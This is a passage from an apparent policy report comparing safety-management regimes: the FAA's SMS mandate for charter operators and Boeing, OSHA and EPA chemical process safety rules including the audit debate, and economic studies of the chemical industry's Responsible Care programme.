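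The voluntary programme also has too few charter operators to show whether SMSs reduce accidents. If 45 operators had taken part throughout 2015 to 2019, they would have had about five accidents in total at the average rate. If SMSs had halved that rate, the total would have been two or three. But operators with no improvement would have three or fewer nearly a quarter of the time by chance. A study would need many more operators or many more years, and would have to allow for how much each operator flew.

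The airlines' safety record is also weak evidence that SMS reduces accidents, even though all airlines have had an SMS since 2018. Between the Colgan crash in 2009 and the collision near Washington's Reagan Airport in January 2025, no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. But that run began six years before the airline rule, and airline accidents had already been falling for decades.

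### Costs without a figure for benefits

The FAA estimated that the 2024 rule would cost $47.4 million a year, of which $35.3 million falls on charter operators. It described the benefits but did not estimate their value. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at about $12.5 million in 2022. At that value, the rule would have to prevent about three charter deaths a year to cover the charter operators' costs, or about one in eight of the average 24 deaths a year these operators had.

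That seems achievable if SMSs work as the FAA expects, and prevented injuries and damage would make it easier. However, the FAA counted only what firms would spend on running an SMS, not what they would spend on fixing the hazards it finds, because nobody yet knew what those hazards would be. Phoenix Air Group said that its fixes had ranged from free to hundreds of thousands of dollars per aircraft. The omission matters because any reduction in accidents has to come from these fixes.

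### Objections from small operators

Small operators mostly objected to using the airlines' rule. In NBAA (2021), a senior vice president of the association said Part 5 was the wrong answer for many charter operators and repair stations. NBAA's *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate* (2026) quotes a charter manager who points out that 54% of charter operators have two aircraft or fewer, yet must comply with the same regulations as an airline with more than 130,000 employees. Trade associations asked the FAA for a simpler set of requirements, or for requirements that varied with a firm's size and complexity.

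The FAA refused, arguing that Part 5 can already be adapted to a firm's size. For example, a small firm could meet the requirement for a hazard-recording process by keeping its records in notebooks and on whiteboards. The FAA also pointed to software with a free basic version that supports every part of an SMS. The NTSB agreed that the rule was flexible enough.

Confidential reporting is hard to scale down, because in a company of three people everyone will know who filed a report. The FAA accepted that full confidentiality may be impossible there, but kept the requirement because even a small company can adopt a policy against reprisals. Air ambulance operators said they cannot pass on the cost of an SMS in higher prices, because Medicare, Medicaid and commercial insurers do not reimburse it.

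The FAA made two concessions. It extended the deadline from 24 months to 36, and it lifted some requirements for operators in which one pilot does everything that affects safety, including refuelling, flight planning and financial decisions. Such a pilot does not need an employee reporting system, since the same person would write and receive the reports, and does not have to appoint managers or communicate with staff. The pilot must still write a safety policy and assess hazards. An operator with one pilot and other employees gets no exemption.

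The FAA considered exempting charter operators with only one pilot in command, along with the smallest air tours, from the SMS rule. By its own figures, this would have removed 548 of the 1,848 charter operators and saved $3 million a year. Of the charter accidents that the FAA had judged an SMS could mitigate, only one involved such an operator. The FAA rejected the option because it wanted every commercial operation under Part 5, as the NTSB had recommended. It argued that passengers expect a safe flight whether the company employs one pilot or many.

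### Declaring compliance

An existing charter operator complies by sending its local FAA office a declaration, signed by a senior manager, that it has developed and put in place an SMS that meets Part 5. FAA's *Part 5 FAQ* (2025) explains that inspectors check the system only after the operator has submitted its declaration, as part of their scheduled surveillance. Their first contact with an operator about its SMS may be a request for a copy of its procedures. The FAA examines the SMS of new applicants for a charter certificate before it lets them fly.

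Because the FAA relies on declarations, there is an enforcement gap between filing and inspection. Part 5 also does not require a third-party audit, whereas offshore operators must pay for one every three years. The FAA reduced the potential penalties for missing the deadline by removing from the final rule wording, proposed in 2023, that would have made every flight without a compliant SMS a separate violation. The agency said it had never intended this.

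Inspection is therefore the main safeguard, and the FAA will have around 2,500 new systems to inspect. In comments on the proposal, trade groups doubted that the agency had enough trained inspectors. At a charter conference in June 2026, an attendee said that some operators had no assigned inspector. AIN's *Rocheleau* (2026), Aviation International News's report from the conference, says that the FAA's deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, advised operators to raise such problems with more senior FAA officials. He said that the FAA did not want an SMS to become "a three-ring binder that sits on a shelf", and that preparations for the deadline were "going really well".

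The FAA had not told NATA how many declarations it had received, so there was little to test this optimism against. The other evidence from 2026 is patchy:

- Hill (2026), in *Over 25% unprepared or just starting to prepare for 2027 SMS mandate*, reported a survey by the helicopter industry's trade association. Just under half of the 77 respondents said that they already complied, and about a quarter had only just begun or had not started.
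- Gollan (2026), in *Surf Air implements Part 135 safety management system*, quoted a press release in which Surf Air said that its subsidiary was one of only nine commuter operators with a confirmed SMS.
- Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026) reported in August that most operators had not yet said they would meet the mandate.

The number of declarations may understate how prepared the industry is. Filing one opens the operator to inspection, even years before the deadline. AIN (2025) reported that charter operators were therefore advised to finish building their SMS before declaring it, so even an operator with a working system has some reason to wait until May 2027. The helicopter survey may overstate preparedness, since companies interested in safety management were probably more likely to answer it.

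Operators that have not started are running short of time. According to NBAA's 2026 article, a company new to SMS needs six to 12 months, and inspectors will check whether it follows its own manual, so copying another firm's manual will not be enough. Charter operators that joined the voluntary programme early have less left to do, but they must also meet the updated requirements by the same date. The FAA refused to accept a private provider's certificate as proof of compliance.

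### Boeing's SMS before the rule

Boeing had an SMS for several years before the 2024 rule applied to manufacturers. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces it to a 2015 settlement with the FAA over production problems, in which the company pledged to introduce one. Boeing announced a comprehensive SMS only in September 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes. The FAA formally accepted it for the company's commercial aircraft division in 2020, under its voluntary programme for manufacturers.

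Boeing's system was voluntary only in a limited sense, because it began as a condition of a settlement with the FAA. About four years still passed between the pledge and the announcement, and in that time the FAA certified the 737 MAX and the aircraft entered service.

The 2020 Act also set up a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture and the arrangement that lets some of its employees do certification work for the FAA. The panel looked at Boeing's policies and activities from 2009 onwards, interviewed staff and ran surveys. Its findings appear in FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, seven weeks after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

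The panel reported 27 findings and made 53 recommendations. It called the way Boeing had put its safety culture into practice "inadequate and confusing" (quoted in Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*) and saw a disconnect between senior managers and other staff. Boeing could not give the panel quantifiable measures of its progress, so the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring whether its efforts worked. In the FAA's four-part model, this monitoring is part of safety assurance.

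The panel also looked at Boeing employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their management, which reduced opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings. Fear of retaliation could discourage the reports on which an SMS depends.

FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the FAA agreed with all the panel's recommendations, 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. A statement on the panel's report at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called for "a real SMS with teeth" at both Boeing and the FAA.

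The 2024 rule gives the FAA some of that enforcement power. Boeing must now have an SMS, can no longer leave the programme and must send the FAA a summary of its confidential employee reports every six months. But the FAA had already reviewed and accepted Boeing's system in 2020, and the panel still found serious weaknesses four years later. The FAA's review on paper had not shown whether employees understood and trusted the system. The FAA will do less than that for charter operators before the 2027 deadline.

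### Firms that can still choose

Repair stations are the largest group covered by ICAO's standards but not by the US mandate. The NTSB, the European Union's aviation regulator, Airbus and several unions asked the FAA to include them. Two trade associations replied that an SMS would duplicate existing safety standards and cost too much, and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney wanted repair stations to stay in the voluntary programme. The FAA said it was still collecting data on whether the benefits would justify the costs, and that adding repair stations would have delayed the rule. It gave a similar answer about thousands of firms that make or modify aircraft parts. It had not asked for such data before including charter operators, although it had been unable to quantify the benefits of including them too.

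Some repair stations will probably join the FAA's voluntary programme because of European rules. The EU has required its own repair stations to have an SMS since December 2022, and it proposed extending the requirement to US stations with European approval, with a deadline of 31 December 2025 for those already approved. Under the draft agreement, joining the FAA programme would count as compliance, and the FAA expected more repair stations to join as a result. Stations that depend on European customers would then need an SMS in practice, even though US law does not require one.

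Suppliers may face similar pressure through contracts. The Aviation Suppliers Association warned the FAA that manufacturers and airlines would pass the SMS requirements on to the companies that sell them parts, and that a supplier with several customers might have to meet several versions of them. The FAA replied that manufacturers already impose quality requirements on their suppliers, and that many parts makers could join its voluntary programme.

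## Process safety rules for chemical plants and refineries

US chemical plants and oil refineries have had to run a safety management programme since 1992, much longer than offshore operators or airlines. It covers process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than everyday injuries such as falls. Most of the programme's elements first appeared in guidance that industry groups wrote after the Bhopal disaster.

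### Guidance after Bhopal

After methyl isocyanate escaped at Bhopal in 1984, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal regulator of workplace safety, investigated American plants that made or used the gas. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the agency's existing standards dealt mainly with routine exposure to chemicals and with equipment for flammable liquids and gases. None set out how to prevent a large release.

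OSHA could still cite employers under the "general duty clause", which broadly requires them to protect workers from recognised hazards, and it used industry standards to support these citations. A company that ignored a voluntary standard therefore already ran some legal risk.

In August 1985 a chemical release in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. OSHA then made special inspections of a small part of the chemical industry and concluded that inspectors needed to look at management systems as well as the physical condition of plants. In its report, OSHA warned that detailed technical specifications "tend to freeze technology" and recommended standards for the overall management of chemical production.

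Industry groups were writing similar guidance. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a professional body, set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which became the best-known publisher of this guidance. The chemical manufacturers' trade association, which also ran Responsible Care, produced a report on process safety management. In 1990 the American Petroleum Institute (API) published Recommended Practice 750 (RP 750), *Management of Process Hazards*. Its 11 elements reappeared almost unchanged in the offshore standard, RP 75.

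Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, went further and recommended that OSHA adopt a standard based on management controls. API and the chemical manufacturers also supported the approach. The chemical industry may have been more willing than offshore operators to accept a mandate because it expected some kind of rule after Bhopal and preferred one based on management controls to detailed specifications.

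### The Phillips explosion and the order from Congress

On 23 October 1989 flammable gas escaped from a reactor at the Phillips 66 plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, and exploded. OSHA counted 24 deaths and 132 injuries. A contractor had been working near the release, so OSHA commissioned a study of contract labour in the petrochemical industry.

OSHA published its proposed standard in July 1990, the same month that an explosion at an Arco Chemical plant killed 17 people. In November, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which required OSHA to issue a process safety standard and listed 14 duties the standard had to impose on employers. OSHA could no longer drop the proposal or put off finishing it, as the offshore regulator later did with its own. It issued the final standard, known as Process Safety Management, in February 1992.

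The standard's 14 elements are not the same 14 items that Congress listed. The table shows where each element had appeared before.

| Element of the 1992 standard | In API's RP 750? | In OSHA's 1990 proposal? | In Congress's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written process safety information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process hazard analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operating procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
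| Safety review before start-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanical integrity of equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Management of change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident investigation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permits for welding and other "hot work" | Within safe work practices | Yes | No |
| Compliance audits | Yes | Yes | Only a periodic review of hazards |
| Contractors | Not as a separate element | Yes | Yes |
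| Employee participation | No | No | Yes |
| Access to trade secrets needed for safety work | No | No | No |

RP 750 contained 11 of the 14 elements in OSHA's standard. Two of the other three, on contractors and employee participation, concern people outside management. OSHA had seen the risks of contract work at Phillips, and Congress insisted that employers consult workers when assessing hazards. The industry guidance had covered engineering and management well, but it gave workers less say.

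The central element is the process hazard analysis, in which a team works through a process, asks what could go wrong at each point and recommends safeguards. The company must update the analysis every five years and audit its whole programme every three. Its own employees can do the audit.

OSHA wrote its own text instead of incorporating RP 750 by reference. Equipment must follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which are not tied to a particular edition of a standard. OSHA therefore avoids the offshore regulator's problem of outdated editions, but companies and inspectors can disagree about which practices count.

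RP 750 was only months old when OSHA proposed its standard, so nobody could observe how many firms would have kept to it voluntarily. The chemical case therefore provides little evidence about participation in voluntary programmes and is more useful for studying what happens after industry guidance becomes law.

### The EPA's programme for neighbouring communities

Congress made the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responsible for protecting people outside the plants. The EPA issued its Risk Management Program in June 1996, more than two years after Congress's deadline. It covers about 11,500 facilities, including refineries, water treatment works and food plants, that hold listed toxic or flammable substances above set quantities.

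Each facility must analyse a worst-case release, keep a five-year accident history, plan for emergencies with local responders and send the EPA a summary called a risk management plan. The EPA sorts processes into three program levels. Program 1 has few requirements and applies where no accident has recently affected the surrounding area and a worst-case release would not reach the public. Program 3, for the most hazardous processes, has essentially the same prevention requirements as OSHA's standard. Program 2 falls between the two and leaves out some of Program 3's elements, such as management of change.

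A large chemical plant therefore answers to two regulators for much the same programme. This should have made regulators more likely to notice an unsafe plant, but neither agency had many inspectors who understood process safety.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid flowed into an old disposal drum that vented straight into the air. The liquid erupted from the drum's stack, formed a vapour cloud and exploded. The explosion injured about 180 people and killed 15 contractors, all of them in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

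OSHA's standard had covered the refinery for more than a decade, and BP had the required programme on paper. In its 2007 report the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue rules, found failures in several of the elements that had come from the industry guidance:

- **Mechanical integrity:** BP started the unit although staff had already reported faulty instruments, including a level indicator on the tower.
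- **Operating procedures:** The procedures were out of date, and operators had routinely departed from them during earlier start-ups.
- **Management of change:** BP put people in the trailers without properly assessing the danger from the unit next to them.
- **Incident investigation:** Vapour had escaped from the same drum before, but BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had passed up chances to replace it with a safer system.

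The Chemical Safety Board also described a "check the box" attitude, in which staff signed off on safety requirements they had not met. It blamed years of cost-cutting and managers' reliance on personal injury rates. Like injury rates offshore, these mostly reflected everyday accidents and were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

OSHA made a similar mistake by choosing workplaces for planned inspections largely by their injury rates, which directed inspectors away from plants like Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board found that between 1995 and 2005, federal OSHA carried out only nine planned comprehensive process safety inspections in the industries it had targeted, none of them at refineries. Inspectors had visited Texas City after deaths and complaints, but those visits dealt with particular incidents and did not reveal the risk of a major explosion.

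The refinery was thus subject to a mandate that the government hardly checked. Enforcement was still stronger than under the voluntary offshore programme, because OSHA could penalise the violations it found. It fined BP more than $21 million after the explosion, a record at the time, and in 2009 proposed a further $87 million, mostly because BP had not fixed hazards it had promised to correct.

In 2007 OSHA began an inspection campaign covering the refineries under its jurisdiction, using lists of specific technical questions. Inspectors found violations across the industry, so BP was not an isolated case. The most common violations were in mechanical integrity, process safety information, hazard analysis and operating procedures. These were among the oldest parts of the standard, and refineries had had 15 years to comply with them. OSHA later extended the campaign to chemical plants.

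The EPA has had the same difficulty. According to *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, the number of qualified inspectors for the Risk Management Program fell to about 35 in 2020, for more than 11,000 facilities. The agency usually aimed to inspect about 3% of facilities a year, and its regional offices often missed that goal. At 3% a year, inspecting every facility once would take 33 years. The EPA can inspect the most dangerous sites more often, but most facilities can expect to audit themselves for decades without an inspector checking the results.

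### Two attempts to require outside audits

An explosion at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, killed 15 people in April 2013, and President Obama ordered agencies to review their chemical safety rules. Under the EPA's resulting rule, published a week before he left office in January 2017, a facility would have to hire a third-party auditor after a reportable accident instead of auditing itself. The rule also required refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to study safer technology and alternatives, such as replacing a toxic chemical with a less dangerous one.

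Neither requirement took effect. The law firm summary *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by Beveridge & Diamond, gives their deadlines as 2021 and 2022, and the EPA rescinded both requirements in December 2019, under President Trump. The agency restored them in stronger form in 2024, under President Biden, then proposed removing or weakening them in February 2026, during Trump's second term.

| EPA rule | Third-party audits | Safer technology | Outcome |
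|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | After one accident | Study required in three industries | Rescinded before the deadlines |
| December 2019 | None | None | Replaced in 2024 |
| March 2024 | After one accident, or where a regulator sees dangerous conditions | Study required at refineries and chemical plants; some must also adopt safeguards | Most new duties due by May 2027 |
| February 2026 (proposed) | None, or only after two accidents in five years | Study required for new processes only | Pending |

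The EPA has therefore required outside audits twice in nine years without collecting any results from a general requirement. Its 2026 proposal cites the lack of data as a reason to remove the audit requirement. In *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, Minovi (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, compares the process to a game of ping-pong and reports that trade associations asked for the 2024 rule's repeal within days of President Trump's return to office.

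The reversals also give a firm good reason to leave compliance until the last moment if it expects the next administration to cancel a requirement. Companies that complied early with the 2017 rule spent money on duties that never applied, and the same may happen with the 2024 rule.

### The EPA's case for removing the requirements

EPA notes in its proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and concludes that many facilities already had successful prevention programmes. The number of registered facilities also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, but this explains little of the change, because accidents per thousand facilities still dropped by 41%, from about 11.9 to 7.0.

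The EPA's strongest argument is that safer technology may cost more than the damage it would prevent. Under the 2024 rule, 662 refineries and chemical plants must assess whether safer designs are practicable and adopt at least one safeguard. Adopting the safeguards would cost $168.7 million a year, while accidents at these facilities caused an average of $277.6 million a year in measured damage between 2014 and 2023. The safeguards would have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for themselves, or 75% if the cost of the assessments is included. The EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half. Its damage figure excludes harms that are hard to price, so the true threshold is somewhat lower.

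The EPA also argues that new technology can bring new hazards and that owners know their own plants best. It would rather find the facilities with poor programmes and use enforcement to make them change. It cites a group of 43 refineries that use highly toxic hydrofluoric acid in one common process, six of which accounted for 89% of the accident costs.

The agency says a blanket rule would burden many safe plants, because 72% of the 662 facilities had no accident between 2019 and 2023. But the 662 had 35 of the 81 accidents in 2023, although they made up 6% of registered facilities. Their accident rate was about 12 times that of the rest. Some of this difference arises because a facility can be listed for having had a recent accident, but the 2024 rule was clearly aimed at the riskier plants.

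### The critics' reply

The Environmental Protection Network answers that accidents fell before the main duties of the 2024 rule applied, so the decline cannot show whether those duties are needed. This is only partly right, because figures from before the rule are the right ones for judging how well the older requirements worked, and they show improvement. However, they cannot show whether outside audits or safer technology would have prevented some of the 81 accidents that still happened.

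The critics also point to repeat accidents. Between 2014 and 2023, 177 facilities had more than one accident. The EPA estimated in 2024 that accidents cost about $540 million a year. *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), from New York, California and other states, lists serious accidents that happened after the EPA's data ended, including a hydrogen sulphide release at a refinery in Deer Park, Texas, that killed two workers and injured 35 in October 2024.

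Past accident rates have not settled the argument over requiring safer technology. In 2019 the EPA found that places with similar requirements had no fewer accidents than the rest of the country. It later re-examined New Jersey, the main example, and decided that zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries were too few to support any conclusion. The FAA had the same problem with charter flights.

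The case against third-party audits is weaker than the case against safer technology, because audits are cheap. Removing them would save at most $7.5 million a year, about 3% of the savings the EPA expects from the whole proposal. The average accident costs about $5.5 million, though a few very large accidents raise that figure. At that average, audits would cover their cost by preventing one or two accidents a year.

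The EPA objects to third-party audits because it found no quantitative evidence that replacing self-audits with them improves compliance. It also doubts that there are enough qualified auditors. However, it accepts that some facilities audit themselves badly, and says that third-party audits brought a "clear direct benefit" where it had required them in settlements. The attorneys general argue that poor self-audits contributed to several accidents.

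One of the EPA's two options would help to answer the question. It would require an outside audit after two accidents in five years and make companies send the EPA data on the audits, and it would expire after ten years. The other option would remove the requirement, leaving only the audits that the EPA obtains through enforcement. That approach depends on inspectors finding the unsafe plants, and the Environmental Protection Network doubts that the agency has enough inspectors.

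The proposal would also remove several duties to workers. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the changes, facilities would no longer have to give workers at Program 3 processes the authority to stop work. Offshore workers have had that authority since 2013. EPA wants its rules to match OSHA's more closely and regards the extra duties as a burden.

The EPA wants to publish limited information about facilities through an online tool. A group of states led by Alabama and Oklahoma welcomed the proposed deregulation but asked for this information to be locked down, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), because they fear that hackers and foreign adversaries could use it.

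The EPA stopped taking comments on 11 May 2026, after receiving about 31,000. In August another law firm, Spencer Fane, expected a final rule by the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The EPA had not announced one by early December, so the 2024 rule remains in force. Unless the agency finishes the revision before 10 May 2027, facilities that have an accident will have to start hiring outside auditors.

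## Chemical manufacturing and the Responsible Care programme

While federal agencies were writing process safety rules for chemical plants, the industry was running its own programme, Responsible Care. It covers pollution, transport and relations with neighbours as well as accidents, and the main US trade association has required its members to take part since 1988. Economists have studied it closely, partly because many chemical firms never joined and can serve as a comparison group. US plants above a certain size must also report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their owners are members.

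### A condition of membership

The programme began in Canada. In the early 1980s Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the Canadian producers' association made its one-page policy statement from 1979 a condition of membership (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). Several companies had earlier balked at signing the statement, partly because their lawyers feared a judge might hold them to it after an accident.

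US producers also had a poor reputation. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), approved Responsible Care in September 1988. The next month its members changed the bylaws to require participation, so a firm could avoid the programme only by staying out of the association.

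The US programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered process safety, employee health and safety, pollution prevention, distribution, product stewardship, and community awareness and emergency response. They specified activities for firms to carry out but set no targets for results. For instance, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met this requirement by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

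Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote. It relied instead on embarrassment, an approach a board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Executives from leading firms could press those from lagging firms at regular meetings.

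In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by industry peers, and more than 60% of members eventually took part. The reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, but did not measure its emissions or look for breaches of the law.

Outsiders who tried to check on participating facilities learned little. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe two attempts to do so by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation. In 1992 the group called 192 facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter were willing and able to share the required information.

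### Who joined

In 1990, about 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms in King and Lenox's data (9%) were members, and they owned about a third of the facilities. Phillips, who managed the programme for the ACC, wrote in *Quality Digest* in 2006 that its 120 or so members had about 90% of US production capacity.

Members tended to be large, specialised in chemicals and well known, judging by a survey in which King and Lenox asked business students which companies they recognised. These firms lose the most when the industry's reputation suffers. Members also polluted more than other firms of similar size making similar products, and were more common in the dirtier branches of the industry. This fits adverse selection, though the dirtier firms may also have joined to get advice from better-run competitors.

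However, many members never separately decided to join Responsible Care. They already belonged to the association for its lobbying and other services when it adopted the programme, and could have avoided the programme only by giving up those services. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that a typical plant's probability of participating rose from 7% to 40% if its owner had belonged to the association before the programme began.

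Small firms had less reason to join. Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), based mainly on the Australian version of the programme, argues that large multinationals drove Responsible Care because they depended on their corporate image, and that their interests differed from those of small and medium-sized companies.

The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one US chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the programme began. Members may also have had some relief from enforcement. Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that members had fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Their overall chance of an inspection was no lower, since accidents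 and complaints also lead to inspections.

### Studies of members' pollution

A simple comparison of members with non-members can make the programme look better or worse than it is, because firms chose whether to join. It will look worse if firms that find it hard to cut pollution join for help or to deflect criticism, and better if firms that would have cut pollution anyway join to get the credit.

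King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities in the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal record of plants' reported emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each facility's emissions with what its size and branch of the industry would predict, and measured how the difference changed from year to year. Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, even after allowing for size, starting level of pollution and other differences.

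King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects analysis, which compares each firm with itself over time, to account for differences between firms that they could not observe. In this analysis, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. The method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore cautioned against concluding that the programme slowed improvement, but were more confident that it had not sped it up.

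The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to non-members. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more fully from the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

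Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed self-selection with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a plant's pollution only by influencing whether its firm joins. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has already done some of what the programme requires. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed there to affect its pollution. For firms with a single plant, they used other factors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme began.

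Their working paper covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, because plants' output figures were not public. Members' plants appeared to pollute about 20% more than comparable plants before the researchers corrected for the kind of firm that joined. After the correction, the difference was 3% to 5% and not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. When the researchers let the effect vary over time, members' pollution was 7% to 9% higher in some periods.

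The version published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and reached a stronger conclusion. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically equivalent non-member plants. That increase equals about four years of the average reduction across the sample, which was 4% a year. The researchers attribute it to moral hazard, with firms using membership as a substitute for cutting pollution.

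The instruments rely on the assumption that lessons from cutting pollution at one plant do not spread to the firm's other plants, yet spreading such lessons is part of the purpose of a company-wide management programme. The researchers' statistical tests did not detect a problem, but the shift from an insignificant result to 15.9% suggests that the size of the estimate depends heavily on the data and the method. None of these analyses found that the programme reduced pollution on average, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

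### Studies of accidents

These toxic releases are mostly routine emissions, and a plant with high emissions can still have a low risk of explosion. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) tested the programme's effect on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

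Before any adjustment, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 for non-members. But members' plants were larger and more hazardous, so the researchers again needed an instrument. They used the share of a firm's toxic releases that federal air pollution limits covered. A firm that must cut these releases finds the programme's pollution code cheaper to follow, so it has more reason to join. The researchers argue that the equipment that removes pollutants from waste gases does little to prevent falls or explosions.

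By this method, membership reduced accidents by an estimated 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. For accidents that involved process safety or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes, the estimated reduction was 5.75, or 86%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 for all accidents, or nearly 30% of the rate members would otherwise have had. Matching cannot account for differences that the data do not record.

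The larger estimates are shaky. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, shows that the estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. The slides also imply that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year but 6.70 process safety and code-related accidents, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first.

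The programme could reasonably be expected to do more for safety than for pollution. The researchers point out that preventing accidents lowers a firm's insurance and liability costs, and that workers also benefit from a safe plant. Closer attention from managers may therefore be enough to improve safety. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not regulate some of the chemicals concerned.

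Any benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. OSHA's process safety standard, which has applied to both members and non-members since 1992, may have helped non-members catch up.

### Outside certification

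In 2002 the ACC decided to require third-party certification. By then, according to Phillips, only 25% of the programme went beyond what the law required, compared with 87% in 1988. Members' performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Some members objected that certification would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork and that there was little proof management systems improved performance.

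The American Chemistry Council's (ACC) certification requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round of audits by the end of 2007. Independent, accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its facilities, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. It can choose between the ACC's own management system standard and RC14001, which adds health, safety and security to the environmental standard ISO 14001. The ACC also began publishing data on each company's performance.

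Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether third-party certification made Responsible Care members safer. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at non-members over the same period. This removes any lasting difference between the two groups, so it matters less that members were larger or riskier to begin with. Across 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, they found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. The result held when they also corrected for firms' choice to join.

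In a preliminary draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that certification had not helped Responsible Care members cut their emissions faster than other plants, although they had expected it to. The final version, published in 2019, covered 821 plants and again found no discernible effect.

Serious accidents are so rare that an analysis of this size could miss a modest improvement. Emissions are not rare, so the second result is harder to explain this way. One possible reason for it is that the earlier years already included some checks, since most members had been through peer review and companies had from 2002 to prepare for the audits. Another is that a company can pass an audit without lowering its emissions, as it can with ISO 14001.

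These findings have only limited bearing on the EPA's dispute over outside audits. The EPA would mostly require audits after an accident, and it could penalise a facility that ignored the audit results. The ACC's main sanction is still loss of membership. Its *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) describes the programme as an obligation for members, but a company that left could go on making chemicals without it. Vidovic and colleagues note that critics doubted the threat of expulsion because the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance, though that record dates from before certification.

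The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports a new low in members' rate of recordable injuries. This rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, as it was at BP's Texas City refinery.

### The Canadian programme

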